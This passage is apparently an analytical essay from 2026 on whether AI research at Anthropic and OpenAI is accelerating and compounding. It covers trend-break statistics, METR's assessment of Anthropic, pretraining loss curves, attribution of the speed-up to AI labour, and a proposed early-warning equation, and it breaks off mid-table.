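The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because setting *c* to zero turns it back into a straight line. A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* made this objection, adding that an extra parameter can always be used to fit the last data point perfectly. Statisticians therefore penalise each parameter. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion:

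BIC = *n* × log(*S*/*n*) + *p* × log *n*,

where *S* is the sum of squared errors, *n* is the number of models and *p* is the number of parameters. Lower values are better.

| Fit to the twelve Claude scores | Parameters | Squared errors | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 28.6 | 15.4 |
| Bend in October 2025, date fixed in advance | 3 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Bend in October 2025, date chosen from the data | 4 | 19.3 | 15.7 |
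| One line with a jump at Fable 5, date chosen from the data | 4 | 12.6 | 10.5 |

The line with a bend at October 2025 does better than the single line only if the analyst had a reason to choose that date before looking at the scores. If the analyst chose the date from the data, it counts as a fourth parameter, and the single line does slightly better.

Even that penalty may be too small, because testing more dates raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tested ten unrelated dates, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be 40 percent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. The analyst can correct for this by simulating thousands of records with no break but with the same release dates and amount of noise as the real record, then finding the best-fitting break in each. The break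 found in the real record is convincing only if it improves the fit by more than the breaks found in 95 percent of the simulated records do.

The search for a bend must also exclude dates near the start and end of the record. In the Claude data, a bend in late May 2026 fits better than one in October 2025, but only one model, Fable 5, comes after it. The May fit implies that Anthropic is now gaining about 150 points a year. Analysts avoid such results by requiring several models on each side of the bend.

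A dozen models can reveal only a large break. If *n* models are spread evenly over *T* years and the bend is in the middle, the standard error of the change in slope is roughly

14 × *σ* / (*T* × √*n*),

where *σ* is the typical distance of a score from the line. For the Claude models, *σ* is about 1.5 points and *T* is 2.3 years, so the standard error is about 2.6 points a year. With so few models, a change has to reach nearly 6 points a year to stand out from the noise. Twelve models could therefore reveal a doubling of Anthropic's pace but not, with any reliability, a 40 percent rise. A longer record helps more than extra models do. Spreading the same number of models over twice the time halves the error, while it takes four times as many models to halve it within the same period.

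This formula is optimistic because it treats the errors as independent. All ECI scores depend on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so one badly calibrated benchmark can shift the scores of several recent models at once. Individual frontier scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

With so few points, the result can depend on which models are included. The slope rises 1.4-fold at the October 2025 bend with Fable 5 and 1.2-fold without it, so this one model accounts for half of the apparent acceleration.

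### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves included a single line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Others steepened continuously, and one was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as an intelligence explosion would. Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did with industrial costs. It scored each curve on data not used to fit it, so extra parameters did not automatically improve the score.

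The separate lines forecast best on three of the four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusion whether it used record-setting models, the main numbered releases, or either of two daily versions of the record. One of the daily versions prevents a company from appearing to progress faster just because it releases models more often.

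The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not trained their models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The 2024 break is therefore well supported for that kind of work, but there is little evidence about other kinds.

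The size and date of the acceleration are less certain. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. April was five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. METR's early evidence of a speed-up rested on six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. A later update shortened the estimated doubling time for recent models from seven months to about three and a half, a 100 percent increase in pace.

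Part of the disagreement may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady progress would seem to speed up as models passed through the easy range and slow down afterwards. This cannot explain the whole break, because progress on ECI, which doesn't use human task times, also sped up.

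Epoch AI could not determine whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating, the distinction that matters most for the question of compounding. On each individual measure, several of the steepening curves forecast about as well as the separate lines. The record therefore fits both a single rise in pace, like laboratory A's, and a continuing acceleration, like laboratory B's.

The break also looks different when each company has its own trend line. A late-2026 post in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) attributes the industry's 2024 break to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models show no break that year. Epoch AI's scores support this, since Anthropic gained about 11 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus, and about 13 points a year from then until October 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's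 pace then roughly doubled in late 2025, and that each company has had one doubling, with a fairly straight trend before and after it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the later break comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with effort equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

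METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main evidence that METR could publish is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models affected this estimate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own estimate, published with a Haiku model, was about 1.7 before the latest internal models could be included.

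Unreleased models can bias a slope if they appear only near the end of the record. Suppose a lab gains 15 points a year and always finishes a model three months before releasing it. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by completion, the newest will be almost 4 points above the trend even though progress hasn't sped up. The effect may be small on METR's chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that two of the chart's unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and that the score gaps are only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

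The 95 percent interval covers only the noise around one way of fitting the data. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

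The public ECI scores give a similar result for the industry as a whole. A line fitted to all companies' record-setting reasoning models, with a bend in October 2025, steepens from 12.5 to 16.9 points a year, a 1.3-fold increase. The change is slightly less than two standard errors, so these scores alone do not establish a second break.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot check it. METR cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to combine it. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's judgement as the biggest single reason they now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*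 (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Other ways to fit Anthropic's record

A single large jump can look like a change in slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that this model may simply have been larger than its predecessors. If so, progress would slow again once Anthropic's training compute returned to its usual trend. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's scores relative to Epoch AI's.

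For public models alone, the jump explains the data better than the bend. In the table of Claude fits, a single line with a jump at Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, has a much lower BIC than a line that bends in October 2025. But only one of those twelve models comes after the jump, so the public data contain almost no information about the slope after it.

The unreleased models fit a jump followed by a somewhat steeper slope, but not a jump followed by a return to the old slope. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay instead started the new slope ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. A jump could therefore account for part of METR's 1.9, but progress after the jump would still be faster than before.

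Fitting one model family at a time gives mixed results. On METR's chart, dprkay's recent trend without the Mythos models rises by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models rise by 27 to 29. The two trends cannot both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, which would make their slope a poor measure of the overall pace. The public ECI scores show a much smaller change. Opus models gained 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5, and 17.5 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 in July 2026.

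| Data and method | New slope relative to old |
|---|---|
| AECI with unreleased models, METR's main fit | 1.9 |
| AECI, METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, all developers included | 1.4 |
| AECI, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.6 |
| AECI, jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.7 |
| Public ECI, record-setting Claude models | 1.4 |
| Public ECI, the same without Fable 5 | 1.2 |
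| Public ECI, Opus models only | 1.3 |
| Public ECI, reasoning models of all companies | 1.3 |

Every figure is above 1, so we can be much more certain that Anthropic sped up than of how much it did. However, the rows are not independent, since most use the same few models from 2026. The public scores also end in the summer, and the fastest progress may have come later. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently.

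If that is right, Anthropic looks more like laboratory B than laboratory A, but the record is too short to test this. A rise from 1.5 to 2 times the old pace would add about 7.5 points a year to the slope. With eight models spread over one year and the same noise as before, the standard error would also be about 7.5 points a year. Spreading the eight models over two years would halve the standard error, but the change would still be only twice as large as the error.

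### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss shows a far sharper break. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss, which it called log-perplexity, for 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The bend is in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year. Afterwards, log-perplexity fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, and the typical probability rose by about 17 percent a year.

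The steeper slope suggests faster progress, because steady progress would make the curve flatten. If effective compute grows at a constant rate and loss follows the usual power law, the part of the loss above its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. But OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs. A slope seven times as steep therefore does not mean that algorithms improved seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

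The size of the break depends partly on how flat the earlier years were. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11 percent higher loss per token. Such a change would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the earlier slope too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact.

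The apparent timing and size of the break also depend on which models are included. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. A chart of only record-setting models would therefore show little pretraining progress between those two releases, and the break would appear later and even sharper. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model finished around March 2026. If so, the steep slope would reflect a backlog of research and would ease once OpenAI had used it up. With less than a year of data since the break, a fit cannot distinguish this from a lasting change of pace.

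OpenAI's capability scores show nothing comparable. Its best ECI score rose by 5.1 points in the four months to December 2025 and by 6.6 points in the four and a half months after that. The two measures can diverge because loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Until 2025, OpenAI improved its models mostly in ways that loss does not measure.

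In a research note of December 5, METR offered a further explanation of why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while ECI and METR's own index, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposal that models differ in how well they use a long output. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a benchmark lets a reasoning model write thousands of tokens before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

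Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows it beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. A lower loss at one company would not mean that it has the better model, because loss also depends on how easy the test text is to predict. OpenAI tests on its own code, which its models may predict unusually well if they were trained on code in a similar style. The companies' tokenizers also differ, so average loss per token refers to a different amount of text at each company.

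Even the steepness of the two curves is hard to compare, because each test text has its own lowest achievable loss, and the same improvement in a model can lower the loss more on one text than on another. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect of using different tokenizers. To remove the other problems, both companies would have to test their models on the same text and show that neither had trained on it.

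## How much of the acceleration is due to AI doing research?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

Suppose Anthropic used to gain 15 capability points a year and now gains 30. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 15 points, Anthropic would gain 18 points a year without it. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (30/18), and other changes account for the remaining factor of 1.2 (18/15).

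The figure applies only to the pace in autumn 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. AI at Anthropic still contributes mainly by helping people. METR says it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic then redacted the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI were also redacted. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz observes that its team had not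 expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. But all the internal data came from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### More compute for experiments

Ruling out training compute leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it, because they have more ideas to test. The argument uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb with research compute included, so that the speed of software progress is proportional to

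(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles what researchers get done and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the lab also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast as it was originally. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of that speed-up and compute for 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

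This assumes that extra compute costs no more per unit than the lab's existing compute. If the price of additional compute doubled whenever the lab doubled its use, the lab would do best to respond to a doubling of researchers' output by adding only about 28 percent more compute. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 62 percent.

Tadepalli infers the expansion of research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company has published no history of its research compute that could confirm it. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, which helped offset the rising difficulty of research, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain a faster pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation, but testing Tadepalli's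 explanation would require a time series that starts before the acceleration.

Some of the disagreement is about which gains to attribute to AI. If Anthropic added compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole speed-up in the ordinary sense, and 80 percent may be right. But returns compound only if progress accelerates with compute held fixed, so the lower share is the relevant one for measuring compounding.

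### Gains that arrive once

nostalgebraist has a different explanation for Anthropic's break. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's break in 2024, because they were too weak to help much. The usual explanation was large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may simply have got the same gain about a year later. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration, nostalgebraist reasons, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace.

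Gains from expanding reinforcement learning eventually run out. When this stage uses 1 percent of a lab's training compute, the lab can expand it tenfold by increasing total compute only 9 percent. Once it uses half, it can't grow much faster than the total. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the explanation, since a lab can shift compute to it from pretraining without increasing the total any faster. However, METR saw the compute figures for each stage and still credited AI.

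OpenAI's sudden fall in pretraining loss may also have a one-off cause. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from later stages of training. gw points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a new model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next big improvement came five or six months later, which left time for another very large training run, since outsiders estimate that one takes three to four months. gw therefore treats ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute as the default explanation.

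The backlog concerns OpenAI, so it doesn't directly bear on METR's 80 percent. But the loss curve has the sharpest bend in any published record, and if gw is right, that bend may have little to do with AI doing research.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Public data that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the research | Labs with similar models speed up at about the same time | Capability scores of several companies |
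| Reinforcement learning came late to Anthropic | OpenAI does not speed up again, and Anthropic eventually slows | Capability scores through 2027 |
| OpenAI released a pretraining backlog | OpenAI's loss soon falls more slowly, and companies without a backlog show no similar bend | Loss curves with more models |
| Labs expanded research compute | The pace follows research compute | None until labs publish its history |

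OpenAI's capability scores are the best available check on the first two explanations. The scores climbed only slightly faster after December 2025, which is closer to nostalgebraist's prediction than to a second doubling of the pace. But with so few models and typical errors of 1.5 points, a doubling could have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI has also published data on its own research, which *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) summarises. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose by about 900 percent after July, and code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher levelled off. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 argues that a real twofold gain from AI should be visible at OpenAI too. The argument is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of that gain. Researchers may be running larger experiments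 or choosing better ones, and a shortage of chips would limit the number they could run however much AI helped.

We also can't tell the explanations apart by looking at which abilities improved. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits reinforcement learning, but AI agents that search for better algorithms by trial and error also do best on such easily checked tasks.

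In spring 2026, Todd thought that a fluke or a one-off jump in training compute explained Claude Mythos Preview better than a feedback loop did (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Later models kept up the faster pace, which makes a fluke less plausible, and METR's finding counts against the compute explanation.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI caused the acceleration, it must have much more than doubled researchers' productivity. Cotra infers a roughly tenfold increase.

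The first step goes from overall progress to algorithms. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. When the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast. In general, the multiple is

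2 + *g*(*T*)/*g*(*A*),

where *g*(*T*) and *g*(*A*) are the old growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra puts it at 2.5 to 3. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, it would be 3.4.

Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. That allowance is about right. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra progress and the other causes also improved algorithms, a multiple of 3 falls to 2.1.

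The second step is to work out how much uplift in labour the faster algorithmic progress would require. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so the required uplift in labour is the square of the multiple, or 4 to 9. The table shows how much the required uplift depends on this assumption, though only the first row is Cotra's.

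| Assumption about labour and compute | Uplift for algorithms 2 times as fast | Uplift for algorithms 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 8 | 27 |
| Equal weights, good substitutes (elasticity of 2) | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Equal weights, poor substitutes (elasticity of 0.7) | 5.4 | 26 |
| Research compute rises in step with the uplift | 2 | 3 |

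Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 hardly changes the answer. Using a weight of one third, roughly salaries' share of the cost of developing a model, or treating labour and compute as poor substitutes changes it a great deal. The last row has the largest effect in the other direction. If Anthropic expanded research compute as Tadepalli supposes, researchers needed to become only two to three times as productive.

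The third step allows for the extra uplift that Anthropic needs to maintain its new pace as research gets harder. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, which was just enough for steady progress. To keep algorithms improving twice as fast, effort must grow ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips still supply a factor of three, so AI must supply the other. With labour at half the weight, uplift must rise ninefold a year. The required uplift is 4 at the start, 7 after three months, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. These figures don't depend on the returns to research, as long as the old pace was steady.

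Cotra's estimate of ten therefore corresponds to about five months of doubled algorithmic progress. If AI alone had kept algorithms improving at twice their old pace since October 2025, the uplift would have had to reach 36 by October 2026. Nobody has reported an uplift that large. This supports METR's view that other causes helped at first, and fits dprkay's suspicion that Anthropic reached double its old pace only recently.

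Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But this is weak confirmation, because people have badly misjudged their own uplift in the past. In spring 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI made Anthropic's staff even four times as fast. According to Todd, Redwood's Greenblatt put the true uplift at about 1.6. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

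The amount of code Anthropic's staff write gives another check. Kwa reports it by quarter, relative to the years before 2025. The other columns apply his equal weighting of coding and other work, then Greenblatt's weight for labour.

| Quarter | Code per person | Implied uplift | Implied speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
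| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times |

In late 2025, when the trend bends, AI's help with coding could have made algorithmic progress only about 1.3 times as fast, while Cotra's first step requires 2 to 3 times. The speedup was still too small in the second quarter of 2026, although the gap had narrowed. The table counts only help with coding. Kwa calculates that a 1.3-fold gain on other work would raise the last uplift from 2.8 to 3.2. But the table may overstate the gain, because AI writes longer code and some of it is barely useful.

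An uplift of ten by October would therefore have required very rapid gains over the summer or much more help outside coding. The figures are easier to reconcile if research compute also grew. With compute rising in step, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes an uplift of 2 at first and about 3.5 after six months, which is close to what the code data imply. This indirectly supports Tadepalli's explanation and suggests that Cotra's estimate of ten is too high, because her estimate assumes that experiment compute kept to its old trend.

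### What could play the part of wartime demand?

To measure AI's contribution the way Lafond and colleagues measured the effect of wartime production, analysts need something that changes how much AI helps researchers, or how much compute they have, for reasons unrelated to how well the research is going.

The change must also be large enough to detect. Only a change as large as Anthropic's whole doubling would stand out clearly in a year's capability scores, so most natural experiments in AI research need data on teams or on daily work.

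**Compute shortages.** The price of renting AI chips usually falls by about 30 percent a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. This shortage was probably not external, because one likely cause was demand for AI coding agents, in which case better AI caused the shortage. Losing a data centre to a fire or local opposition would be a better case. With Greenblatt's weights, a lab that lost 30 percent of its research compute would make algorithmic progress 15 percent more slowly. At Anthropic's current pace, that is about 3 points a year, too little to see in capability scores. A shortage also limits both experiments and AI researchers, so it would measure the importance of compute better than that of AI. That would still be useful, since the weight on compute is one of the least certain parts of Cotra's inference.

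**Staggered access to new models.** A lab could give a new model to some research teams a few weeks before the others and compare their progress. The effect could be large. Code per person at Anthropic more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when staff probably began using Mythos Preview. By Kwa's method, that is a 1.5-fold gain in research output. If 20 teams got such a model a month before another 20, and monthly output varied by about 50 percent from team to team, the gain would be more than two and a half times the standard error.

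Whether the variation is external depends on how the lab chooses which teams get the model first. Managers would choose the teams that could make best use of it, which would exaggerate the benefit, so the lab would need to choose at random. Staff might accept this more readily than METR's trials, because the teams that wait would still have the previous model. The lab would also have to measure improvements in training efficiency instead of lines of code, and stop the early teams from sharing results with the others during the trial.

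**Research areas that AI helps unequally.** Suppose AI agents do most of the work of speeding up training code but help little with choosing training data. If the yearly gain from better code rises from 20 to 60 percent while the gain from better data rises from 20 to 30 percent, the first increase is 30 points larger, which estimates AI's extra contribution to training code. An effect of this size would be easy to see. The necessary records probably exist, since METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it published no attribution for individual stages.

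The weakness is that AI helps most in areas where a program can check the results, and these areas may have sped up for other reasons, such as managers moving people and chips into them. Analysts could reduce the problem by ranking the areas by how well an older model did in each, then checking whether the gap between high- and low-ranked areas widens just after each new model arrives. A steady difference between areas would not produce this pattern. But progress in one area can also speed up others. For example, faster training code frees chips for experiments on data. This makes the measured difference too small.

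**Anthropic's 14-day wait.** In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The length of the wait doesn't depend on how well the research is going, so it is external in the required sense. But the wait begins when a new model is ready, and other things change at the same time, so its start is not external. There is also no obvious comparison group unless safety researchers can use the model from the first day.

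If a new model makes algorithmic research 20 percent faster, a two-week wait would lower Anthropic's capability score by less than 0.2 points. Individual scores are typically off by 1.5, so detecting the difference would take hundreds of models. Daily records are more promising, since a 20 percent rise in completed experiments on the fifteenth day, when the model becomes available, could be visible after a single release. But researchers who know the date can put off suitable work until then, which would make the rise larger than the real benefit. Anthropic could avoid much of this by randomly choosing each wait's length, between one and four weeks, and telling staff only on the day it ends.

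## How would an early-warning indicator be built from these methods?

A natural experiment measures AI's contribution once. For an early warning, analysts would have to repeat the measurement every few months and compare each result with an alarm level they had set in advance.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

One way to look for runaway growth is to fit a curve to past data. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and note, a month before that date, that the population was still finite.

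Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used six tests to look for the mechanism that would accelerate growth, instead of looking at the growth curve. If machines were taking over the work that produces growth, productivity should grow faster, and capital should earn a rising share of income and grow faster than output. Information technology should make up a rising share of capital, and capital should substitute easily for labour. The productivity gains that official statistics miss should also be growing. Only two of the six tests were positive, and at their current pace those trends would need about a century to reach the required levels. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the tests used little data from a short period and a very opinionated model of technological change.

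The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates such tests every month. Five of its twelve measures cover three of Nordhaus's signs, and the other seven add others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The Lab leaves out the ratio of capital to output because automation could raise or lower it. For each measure, the researchers simulate many histories in which the old trend stops in 2010. They count a reading as strong evidence if it is above 95 percent of the simulated ones, and as mild evidence if it is above 80 percent. In July 2026, two readings were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. The Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

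The two strong readings come from series that have merely kept rising as before. They count as strong because the Lab deliberately ran simulations that assume the trend stops. An indicator for AI research needs to assume the trend continues, so that steady growth counts as normal, because algorithmic efficiency has grown quickly for years without compounding. The Lab's measures would also give a late warning, because they respond only after AI has changed the wider economy.

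### The equation

For AI research, the mechanism to look for is the effect of AI's own work on algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues consider tracking the loop gain over time arguably the most important empirical task for judging whether progress will become self-sustaining. The methods developed for factories suggest fitting this equation to quarterly data:

Δlog *A* = *h* + *b*(H) × Δlog *E*(H) + *b*(A) × Δlog *E*(A) + error.

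Here Δ is the change since the previous quarter, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *E*(H) and *E*(A) are the cumulative research efforts of humans and AI. The constant *h* is the exogenous time trend. The two exponents measure how much efficiency rises with each kind of experience. If the lab also changes how fast it adds experiment compute, the equation needs a separate term for compute, or *b*(A) will include the benefit of the extra compute.

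AI effort is the compute that runs AI researchers, adjusted for model quality at 16 to 35 percent per ECI point.

The equation uses changes rather than levels to reduce the risk of a spurious relationship. Lafond and colleagues found signs of this risk for about half of their technologies when they fitted levels. AI effort should also be measured in an earlier quarter than the efficiency gain, because a lucky discovery improves the models and so raises AI effort. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses half a year as a plausible delay between a gain in capability and its effect on research, which suggests a lag of two quarters.

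To convert *b*(A) into a loop gain, let *q* be the percentage by which AI effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent and the number of chips stays fixed. If only AI's experience matters, efficiency is proportional to *E*(A)^*b*(A), and AI effort is proportional to *E*(A)^(*b*(A) × *q*). Dividing this effort by the experience so far gives the percentage growth rate of experience, which is proportional to

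*E*(A)^(*b*(A) × *q* − 1).

Growth therefore speeds up when the loop gain, *b*(A) × *q*, is greater than one. The ECI estimates put *q* between 1 and 2. Multiplying the error band of *b*(A) by *q* gives a band for the loop gain, but the true band is wider because *q* is also uncertain.

Outsiders cannot fit this equation yet, because no lab has published a history of its AI effort. Tadepalli's experience curve for AI treats all research as one quantity. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, existing evidence is not enough to estimate separately how strong the feedback is and how fast research gets harder.

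### Letting the AI coefficient change

As AI takes over more kinds of research, *b*(A) should change, so the estimate should give recent quarters more weight. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a similar rolling estimate. It uses a moving window of data to measure how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the level of capability, then tests whether that elasticity is above one. This elasticity alone cannot separate the effect of AI's research from that of a growing stock of chips, but the same moving window works for *b*(A).

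If each quarter's weight halves every year, the data behind an estimate are about 16 months old on average. Halving the weight every six months cuts the average age to about 7 months but makes the estimate noisier.

### Two invented histories

The following example applies the equation to two invented histories covering three years. In the first, returns compound. Each quarter, efficiency grows by 0.08 doublings plus 0.8 times the growth in AI experience. With *q* at 1.5, the loop gain is 1.2. In the second, AI research has no effect, and efficiency grows by 0.40 doublings a quarter with time alone. Efficiency starts out growing at the same rate in both, roughly tripling each year.

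The two histories have the same AI effort and the same random shocks, which are typically about 0.1 doublings. For AI effort to match, the lab in the first history has to use fewer chips as its models improve. Human effort grows steadily, so its contribution is included in the constant. All figures are in doublings per quarter.

| Quarter | Growth in AI experience | Growth in efficiency, compounding | Growth in efficiency, time trend only |
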